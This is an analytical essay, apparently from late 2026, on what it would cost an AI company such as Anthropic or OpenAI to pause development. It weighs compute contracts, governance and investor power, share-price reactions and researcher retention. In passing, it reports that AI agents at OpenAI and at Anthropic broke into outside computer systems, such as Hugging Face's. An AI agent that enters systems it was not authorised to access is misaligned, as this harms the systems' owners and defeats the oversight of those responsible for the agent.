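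Safety research would have to compete with customers for the contracted chips. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand than computing to serve it. In the first half of the year it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. An extra dollar of computing would earn less than that, because the average includes the most profitable customers, but still a good deal more than a dollar. A manager who moved $1 billion of chips from training to safety would therefore give up several billion dollars of sales. During a pause, when the company is already giving up growth, it would be tempted to use the chips for customers instead.

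If a pause drove some customers away, the company would be paying for machines that nobody was using, and it could give them to safety researchers without losing sales. Fixed contracts therefore make a pause more expensive, but they also make computing for safety research nearly free once those customers have left. This helps only if the company can still pay the bill and its researchers are ready to use far more computing than before.

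Renting out the spare capacity would bring in some cash. SpaceX did this while training its own model. According to its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX used its computing for Grok and also sold some of it to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month under the first agreements. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term computing cost much more than Anthropic paid under its long contracts, so a leader that rented out its machines then might even have made a profit, if its suppliers allowed it to sublet them.

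A leading company that paused could rent out the chips it had contracted for, but the companies that need tens of thousands of chips at short notice are mostly other AI developers. Renting to one of them would recover part of the leader's payments but also speed up a competitor. The leader could require renters to use the chips only to serve customers, but a renter could then move its own chips from serving customers to training. If the other leading companies paused too, the leader wouldn't be helping a rival catch up, but all of them would have spare chips and the rent would fall.

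## What investors expect and what they can do about a pause

Investors supplied most of the savings that would carry Anthropic through a pause, and they paid a price that depends on years of fast growth. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its third-quarter run rate of $68 billion. If investors want a return of 10% a year, and the market values the company in five years at eight times its revenue, as it might a mature and very profitable technology company, Anthropic would need revenue of about $300 billion by then. That means growing by 35% every year. If revenue stood still for the first year, it would have to grow by 45% a year for the next four.

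An investor who thinks a pause endangers the company's growth can vote against the managers, sue them, refuse to put in more money, or sell their shares.

### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic set out its structure on the cover of its October filing:

1. Besides shareholders' returns and its public purpose, a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.
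2. The independent trust that elects most of the directors, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also remove them. Its special class of stock pays it nothing, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.
3. The founders' single share, with its 50.1% of ordinary votes, also decides who fills the remaining board seats.
4. Members of the public buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote, and employees get a class that votes only on a few matters.

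Outside shareholders therefore can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. They also can't sell control to a hostile bidder, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that the company warned investors of this.

A pause would normally start with management, since the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer can hold a model back themselves. The trust can't order one, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei either. If the trustees wanted a pause and he refused, they would have to elect directors willing to overrule or replace him. The trustees could end a pause the same way.

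In early October, before the listing, the trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors held the other three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties. Together, those three could have defeated the trust's directors on any question, including a pause. loops expected Anthropic to change its charter again just before listing, so the current rules may differ.

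Amodei can't direct the founders' share alone. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, Financial Express reported, so four of the seven could presumably outvote the other three. The same article lists the founders' ordinary shares, which total about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. Amodei's own holding was worth about $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. A shareholder vote doesn't threaten him, but a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of his holding by $2.6 billion.

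The founders keep control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The columnist found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use the trustees' board majority against them. After the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Even a majority of shareholders would then need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors it elects.

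loops found nothing in the charter that lets shareholders override the trust. But Anthropic hasn't published the trust's own agreement, and loops presumed that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the trust's protection depends on how large that majority is and whether the founders' shares count towards it.

### What a lawsuit could achieve

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still go to court. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the balancing duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price on 30 November, about 18,800 Anthropic shares would have been enough. Shareholders of an unlisted company must together own 2%. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, that stake was worth about $17 billion, so only a handful of owners could have sued.

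An investor who sued over a pause would find it difficult to win. Directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A six-week delay for security work would easily meet this standard. A two-year pause while the company's savings ran out would be a closer call. An investor who cared about safety could also sue on the ground that the directors had ignored the public purpose, but would find it just as hard to win. People who own no shares can't sue under this duty, even if the company's models harm them.

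Investors can also claim that a company misled them. That claim would be harder for anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November, because the company had given fair notice that it might pause. Its prospectus said that safety measures could slow its progress. It also warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders in the near term, as NDTV Profit reported. This would hurt because, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic said in the filing that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had told investors to look in the filing for signs that stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

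### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. At that point the foundation also owned about 26% of the business, a stake worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft owned about 27%. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation gets richer when the company does. It intends to spend the money on charity, but a long pause would leave it with less to give.

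The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, and they attached conditions to it. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a particular model.

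OpenAI's rules look stronger than Anthropic's on paper, but they have two weaknesses. First, when the structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and checked it, though the conditions called for a little more separation later. Second, the committee's explicit power is over releases, while the plan to lead and then slow down mainly requires someone to slow training. Formal power over a chief executive can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days.

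| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can order a pause | Chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board | Chief executive, board, and the foundation's safety committee (releases) |
| Can block or reverse one | Chief executive, board majority | Board majority; the chief executive, unless the committee ordered it |
| Can change who decides | The trust (most directors), the founders (the rest) | The foundation (all directors) |
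| Outside shareholders | Can sue, but can't outvote the founders | Can sue only with a 2% stake, and can't elect directors |

### Refusing to put in more money

In the autumn of 2026, shortly after pausing some of its own work, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. By 23 October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion because some investors resisted the higher price, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026). A week later it had also cut the amount to $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments, and the first instalment was likely to be smaller still, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports*. All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

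The reported reasons for the reduced valuation don't include the pauses, so investors don't appear to have been punishing the company for slowing down. Rai mentioned doubts about whether data centres would earn back their cost, fatigue after several years of enormous funding rounds, and investors who wanted to see Anthropic's share price before committing. Technology shares were also falling. The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.65% in October, its worst month since March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. One OpenAI backer said the fundraising had begun amid enthusiasm and then met a sudden reversal in the market. Even the reduced valuation was 47% above the one from March.

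The smaller sum hurt OpenAI more than the lower price. Raising $30 billion would have meant selling 2.1% of the company at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, or 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. Even at half the original valuation, OpenAI would have sold only 4.1%. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can accept a much lower price without giving up much of itself, as long as someone will buy. Investors have power over a pause mainly when they won't invest at any price, which happens in bad markets or when a company looks close to failing.

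OpenAI had also been considering a stock-market listing in 2026. Altman ruled it out, telling Fortune in September that a listing at this stage would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for safety and alignment. Shares were still rising when he spoke, and the Nasdaq didn't reach its highest close until 6 October, so the later fall in the market can't explain his remark. A listing would probably have gone well at the time, which supports his explanation.

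Other motives would fit the dates too. OpenAI hoped at the time to raise $30 billion privately at a price 64% above its last one, so it may have thought it could do without a listing. A listing would also have required a prospectus describing its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, just as Anthropic's prospectus described break-ins by its own models. And according to the Financial Times, OpenAI may list in the first half of 2027. If alignment was the real obstacle, Altman must expect a lot of progress on it within a few months. Safety was probably one reason among several. Since October, market conditions have been a separate reason for OpenAI to wait, so the fact that it is still private is no longer evidence about safety.

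Anthropic's private investors had more influence before it listed, when it needed them for each new round. The Information reported that some of them wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* repeated this, but also quoted another Anthropic investor who called the warnings credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would speak so candidly. If the investors who wanted a softer tone pressed Amodei, it had little effect. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and in November he delayed his own company's next model. Investors were competing to get into Anthropic's rounds that year, so a threat to stay out would have put little pressure on the company.

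NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) reported that the $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's listing went to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD and Broadcom. Such partners generally hold shares without votes, but several of them sell Anthropic its chips or computing capacity. They could press for faster growth in contract negotiations, where the founders' 50.1% doesn't help. Similarly, a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates was likely to be the largest participant in OpenAI's round, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region.

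Anthropic doesn't need new money for a short pause, so investors' refusal to provide it would matter only if sales had stalled and its larger computing bills were arriving. By then investors would be judging several years of results, and they might forgive an old pause if growth had resumed.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had priced them at $83, above the $70–78 it first proposed, and the offering raised about $81.3 billion. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at about $97.

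The shares soon fell, dropping below $83 on 24 November in a broad sell-off of technology shares, according to *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (Zoller, 2026). On 27 November they rose by about 11%, to $91.88.

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares then rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to WPXI.

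This may not mean that investors accept a pause, or even like one, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day. These funds hold the shares in a published index, so they must buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever they think of it. MSCI, which compiles some of the most widely used indices, added Anthropic as of the close on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had announced earlier.

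*Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) reported an estimate from the bank Berenberg that index funds would have to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month. Another estimate put their purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering, or about 284 million shares. Funds that track MSCI's indices account for only part of either figure, but traders who know that funds must buy on a certain day often buy ahead of them. The price was already up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday, and EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) attributed both that and Friday's rise to the approaching change. More than half of Monday's gain came after the opening jump, which fits funds buying towards the close better than investors reacting to news they had read that morning.

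Other factors may have helped raise Anthropic's share price at the same time. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), published on a Chinese financial site, noted that several banks had just begun covering the shares and recommended buying them. It also mentioned bargain hunters, who bought when the price fell below $83, and suggested that Amodei's safety proposals had helped by reassuring some investors about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. Nolan reported rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors may have taken them as a sign that its lead had grown.

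The effect of a six-week delay on the share price would be hard to see even on a quiet day. If the delay pushed all future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else, the company would be worth about 1.1% less, or $1 a share, at a discount rate of 10% a year. The shares rose by $14.57 that day and by about $9 on the Friday before, when there was no pause to react to. A delay that permanently cut Anthropic's profits by 5% would have lowered the price by about $4.60, and the other buying could have hidden that too. The price suggests that investors didn't panic, but it can't show whether they approved.

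Some investors could have sensible reasons to welcome a delay. Many of the doubts behind October's sell-off were about companies spending too much on AI too quickly, and a slower company might waste less. This applies less to Anthropic, which owes most of its computing bills whether or not it trains a model. Zoller reported that Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, took the opposite view of the industry as a whole, warning that building data centres more slowly could hurt development, future revenue and share prices.

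If Anthropic extends the delay in January, the share price that day should better reflect what investors think of pausing. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Most of the forced buying should be over by then, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 and the main FTSE indices on 21 December. Employees and early investors will also be able to sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, when their agreement not to sell ends, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

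A lower share price wouldn't remove Amodei, but it would still hurt the company. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so recruits would want more of them. It would also have to issue more shares to buy another company or raise the same amount of money, and the founders would lose wealth. These effects build up over months, so they would do little to deter a six-week delay but more to deter a year-long pause.

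### Earnings targets and safety in other industries

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), the economists Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied what happens to safety when managers are trying to meet investors' expectations. They matched injury records that American workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator with analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned those workplaces. They then compared companies that met or just beat the forecast, which are more likely to have strained to reach it, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

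In years when companies just met their forecasts, about one employee in 24 suffered an injury or work-related illness, compared with about one in 27 otherwise. That difference of roughly 12% amounts to about 46 more people injured or ill each year in a company with 10,000 workers. The companies that just met their forecasts had also given employees heavier workloads and cut spending that managers can easily adjust, which could include training and maintenance.

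The comparison doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because a rush of orders could both lift profits to the target and make a factory more dangerous. But the gap was larger where workers were less unionised and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, which a rush of orders alone wouldn't obviously explain. This suggests that managers cut safety when doing so costs the company little and workers have less power to object.

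Analysts now forecast Anthropic's results, and the company could cut safety spending, such as monitoring, testing and research, without losing sales that quarter. Delaying pretraining barely affects the current quarter's profit, so the pressure to meet a forecast would be strongest when the company was about to withhold a finished model near the end of a quarter. That pressure would also tend to lead to smaller testing budgets and shorter reviews, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a cancelled pause.

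In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied how listing on the stock market changes a company's research. He compared American companies that filed to list and completed the listing with companies that filed and then withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones would mislead, because companies often list when their best research is already behind them. Weaker companies may be the ones that withdraw, so he used movements in the Nasdaq after filing to isolate the effect of listing. A company is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq happens to fall in the two months after it files, and that fall shouldn't otherwise change the quality of its research years later.

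The companies that listed then produced lower-quality patents. Other inventors cited their new patents about 40% less than they would have if the companies had stayed private, although the number of patents didn't fall. The listed companies partly made up for this by buying inventions from outside. If Anthropic followed the same pattern, it would still publish a great deal of safety research after listing, but less of it would be new or important, so the time gained by a pause would be worth less.

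Bernstein's finding that innovation declines after companies go public may not apply to Anthropic. The companies he studied filed between 1985 and 2003, and patents are a poor measure of work on whether an AI model is deceiving its developers. The decline was also smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders, and Anthropic's founders are better protected than almost any of the managers he studied. But part of the decline came from skilled inventors leaving after the listing, and the founders' control of the votes doesn't stop employees from resigning.

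## Whether researchers leave a company that slows down

A researcher who dislikes a pause can resign and start work at a rival within weeks. People who expect this say that researchers want to work on the strongest models, use the most computing capacity and have their work released quickly. They think a company that slows down offers less of all this, so its researchers will go to one that hasn't.

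The argument holds only if the pause causes the departures and the people who leave join a faster company. A researcher who moves to a university weakens the company without strengthening its rivals, and one who would have resigned anyway would not be leaving because of the pause. The effect on researchers also depends on what the company pauses. Delaying pretraining leaves the pretraining team short of work, banning internal use takes away everyone's best tool, and withholding a finished model keeps the public from seeing what the researchers made.

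### Why a few departures matter

Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. Much of what they know is unpublished, including which approaches failed. If a leading company spent four months on a training method that didn't work, a researcher who left for a rival could save the rival those four months in one conversation.

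Researchers who leave can't lawfully take code or documents with them, but it is hard to stop them from using what they remember. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes among the ways companies try to keep AI researchers, but these agreements can work only where courts enforce them. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain.

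People also tend to move in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind, according to Nolan.

A researcher who joins a rival also widens the difference between the companies by two, because the leader loses one researcher and the rival gains one. Suppose a leader and its rival each have 500 researchers. If ten leave the leader, the rival has 2% more researchers than the leader if they go to other industries and 4% more if they join the rival.

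### Google's chatbots

Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena at Google. Google demonstrated it in public in 2020 and later renamed it LaMDA, but held it back from general release. His colleague Noam Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that large companies worry about launching something that "can say anything", and weigh the risk against the possible gain. The two men left Google in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

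In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licensing deal with Character.AI that brought back its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Getting Shazeer back was a key motive, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. About 30 members of Character.AI's research team, out of a total staff of roughly 130, also joined Google, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

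This is good evidence that talented people will leave a company that won't release their work. But Google was protecting its reputation, and it didn't tell its researchers when the wait would end. A company that delayed pretraining for six weeks and kept releasing upgrades would give its researchers much less reason to leave. The departures also did little to help Google's main rivals. Character.AI stopped developing its own models after the 2024 deal, so Google's main loss was three years of the founders' work.

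Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. He had been co-leading Gemini's development, and Google was releasing new models often, so a slowdown doesn't explain the move. He gave no reason in his public post. Former employees told reporters that Google's researchers had to navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. If that was why he left, a pause could sometimes help a company keep people, because chips that aren't training a new base model are free for other research.

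### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. The board reinstated him within days.

The board hadn't dismissed Altman to slow the company down, so the episode is weak evidence about whether staff would leave over a pause. It does suggest that employees can overturn a board's decision if nearly all of them threaten to leave at once and another company is ready to hire them. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but standing by the decision would have left them with almost no staff.

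Money probably played a part as well. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors, and the crisis put the sale at risk, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back whatever they thought of the board's complaint. The letter they signed doesn't show how many were thinking of the sale. If a chief executive the staff trusted announced a pause, the same loyalty might lead them to support it.

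### Researchers who left because their company moved too fast

Some researchers have instead resigned because they thought their company gave safety too little priority. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems until 2024, when he resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* also described the departures of Daniel Kokotajlo, who lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and William Saunders, who thought its culture made thorough safety testing difficult.

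Anthropic has lost people this way too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned in September. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he had the skills a company racing ahead most needs. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest.

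Many of Coxon's colleagues shared his reason for leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Six of the dozen employees of the leading companies interviewed for the Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) said that some staff were urging top executives to pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees had signed a statement asking for the means to slow the whole industry.

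However, Hubinger and Pachocki both kept their jobs. Coxon thought many people at Anthropic stayed because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Someone who believes this is unlikely to leave for a faster rival during a pause, but is also unlikely to resign if the pause never comes, so executives have little reason to fear losing such employees either way.

Public resignations probably give a misleading picture of why researchers leave. A researcher who resigns over safety has good reason to say so publicly, while one who leaves because the work has slowed or the pay is better elsewhere usually announces the new job without giving the reason. Safety researchers are also overrepresented among public resignations, and most of the people who could help a rival catch up work on something else.

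A pause should help a company keep its safety staff and recruit more, and a company following the lead-then-slow plan needs them for its work during the pause. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices also suggests that a pause would help with recruitment, though Mowshowitz has doubts about the account.

### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks millions of careers. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explained that they show the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who stayed through their second year. Nolan reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that follows 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies.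 Zeki compares how many people join with how many leave.

| Company | Still there after two years (2025 report) | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for caution, does best on both measures, so that reputation evidently doesn't drive researchers away. But Anthropic was also growing faster than its rivals, which inflates the second figure. Zeki estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If each started a year with 100 researchers and grew at those rates, Anthropic would hire about 159 people and lose 7, while OpenAI would hire about 118 and lose 21. Anthropic would still lose only a third as many, but that is a smaller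 advantage than the ratio of 22 to 5.7 suggests.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These ratios may be based on few people, because OpenAI wasn't among the six companies that Anthropic hires from most often, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because the companies were so small and young.

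DeepMind's decline is more informative, because its staff gave reasons for it. In 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Five current and former employees told Nolan that colleagues had left for cash offers, for shares in companies that were about to list, and out of frustration with Google's place in the race. That frustration supports the claim that researchers want to be at the front. But DeepMind had also turned towards improving and selling Gemini, and had made it harder to publish research. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" asked to build products. They were unhappy because the company was hurrying to release products.

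The complaint about Google's place in the race is about being behind, and a leader that pauses isn't behind at first. Rivals have tended to match the leader's best score in three or four months, so a six-week pause would usually end before researchers could move to a company with a stronger model. A company that paused for a year would probably be behind for most of it. I would then expect it to lose people, starting with those who train new base models, because they would have had little to do.

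### Money or pace

In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a new AI division, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Many accepted even though Meta's models were behind its main rivals' at the time, so working on the strongest model was not their only concern. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, 25% to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. Money explains the moves to Meta better than the company's pace of AI development does, though Meta could also promise researchers a great deal of computing capacity.

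Andrew Tulloch joined Meta on a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion and resigned within a year. He waited until Meta had released the models he was working on, according to ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, which speculated about whether he would found a company or join Anthropic. If the reported sum was right, even a very large offer may not keep a researcher for long.

Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Whether or not they were devoted to safety, they had a financial reason to stay, because anyone who stayed also kept shares that were rising very fast. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic arranged for employees and other holders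 to sell shares at $25.91 each. In November the company listed at $83. A researcher who held $20 million of shares in April and kept them all had about $64 million at the listing price. Nobody could be sure of that gain in 2025, but an employee who cared only about money and expected Anthropic to grow could sensibly have turned down a lot of cash.

Anthropic was careful, close to the front of the field and about to make its staff rich at the same time. Researchers could have joined or stayed for any of these reasons, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show which mattered most.

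### How shares change a researcher's interest in a pause

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's current and former employees held options with paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The options let them buy shares at a fixed price, $2.91 on average. About $73 billion of the gains had already vested. The other $46 billion would go only to people who stayed, an average of about $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, though some will get far more than others. Anthropic has also promised staff shares, which vest over time too.

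These holdings give employees a reason to dislike a pause but also discourage them from leaving over one. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of vested shares and $9 million that will vest over the next three years. A pause that lowered the share price by 10% would cost her $1.9 million. If she resigned, she would also give up the unvested shares, now worth $8.1 million, and a rival would have to offer at least that much to match them. She might argue against the pause in meetings, but she would probably stay. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* reported that Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, gave CNN much the same explanation for why so few people leave Anthropic, saying that they know what leaving would cost them.

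Before a listing, employees have few chances to sell, so most of their wealth depends on the company's next share price. A pause just before the listing could have postponed or shrunk every employee's payout. After a listing, employees can sell shares to spread their risk. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and will let them sell up to 35% more after it publishes its results for 2026. If the researcher in the example sold 45% of her vested shares, the same fall in price would cost her $1.45 million instead of $1.9 million. She could also afford to leave for any reason, including boredom during a long pause. Bernstein found that skilled inventors tended to leave after their companies listed.

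Early employees have already made so much that a pause could hardly change their lives. Options that Anthropic had granted by the end of 2023 carried an average price of 52 cents. But the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its present staff joined later, and many of them have yet to receive most of their shares through vesting. These employees have the most to lose if a pause holds the share price down for several years, and a rival can buy them out for less if their shares have fallen.

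Anthropic tries to hire people who would accept losing money if it slowed down. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that it asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted anonymously that they wouldn't be happy. The question probably deters some people who care only about money, but others will have guessed the answer Anthropic wants. Amodei has reportedly worried that wealth could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission.

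Employees who plan to donate their shares can have the same interest in a higher share price as those who plan to keep them. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company matches some donations by its staff. Someone who plans to give $5 million of shares to charity has a reason to want them to be worth $10 million, and may find it easier to oppose a pause for the charity's sake than for their own.

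After the first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Executives can therefore discuss a possible pause without much fear that staff will sell first. But staff who hear about the pause can't sell to avoid a fall in the share price, so they have more reason to talk the executives out of it.

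Employees have some formal power too. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. If the directors it elected insisted on a long pause against the founders' wishes, employees whose savings depended on growth could help decide the outcome.

### What data would settle it

The best evidence would come from comparing departures from a company that pauses with departures from its rivals over the same months, team by team. If researchers leave because work has slowed, pretraining staff should start leaving once the pause begins, mainly for companies that are still training. If they leave for money, they should go soon after large blocks of shares vest, whether or not the company has paused, and join whichever company pays most. If they leave over safety concerns, the pausing company should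 lose fewer people than before, and its rivals should lose more.

Rejected offers would also be useful evidence. If two jobs are otherwise alike, a researcher who refuses $30 million from a company that is behind and accepts $20 million from one that is ahead values pace at $10 million or more. Recruiters at the leading companies must know of many such cases, but they have no reason to publish them. Researchers' own explanations are less reliable, since people rarely tell an employer that they are leaving for the money.

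Even with good records, it would be difficult to measure a short pause's effect on departures. A company with 1,000 researchers that loses 7% of them a year would expect about eight departures in six weeks. If a six-week pause raised that to 12, nobody could tell the increase from chance. Departures would have to roughly double, or the pause would have to last longer, for the effect to be noticeable.

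Anthropic's own delay may still be running, or only just over, when the company publishes its 2026 results, presumably early in 2027, and employees can sell more of their shares. If some pretraining researchers resign that spring, it would also be hard to tell whether they were tired of waiting for a new model to train or had stayed until they could sell their shares.

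## What companies gave up when they held back

Estimates of what a pause would cost rely on how customers, suppliers, investors and researchers usually behave. Frontier companies have also held things back several times since 2022, sometimes waiting before anything had gone wrong and sometimes stopping because their models had just got into someone else's computers.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before the public had seen a chatbot of that quality, and decided not to release it. Amodei has since said that the company feared starting a race and wanted more time to make such systems safe. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 started the race anyway, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023.

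Anthropic was perhaps three to five months ahead of OpenAI in having a chatbot ready, but it probably wasn't ahead in building models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it.

Anthropic had nothing on sale, so the delay didn't reduce its sales, but the company gave up the chance to sell the first chatbot that most people tried. Individual subscribers still bring in at most about a fifth of its revenue. The delay may not be the reason, because OpenAI also had more money and Microsoft's backing, and might have won the consumer market even if it had launched second. Outsiders can't fully verify this account, but it is believable because Anthropic had published research on its own chat assistant in April 2022.

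### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not sell it to the public. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely, although Google had done much the same with LaMDA. Anthropic's reason was that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their software first, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

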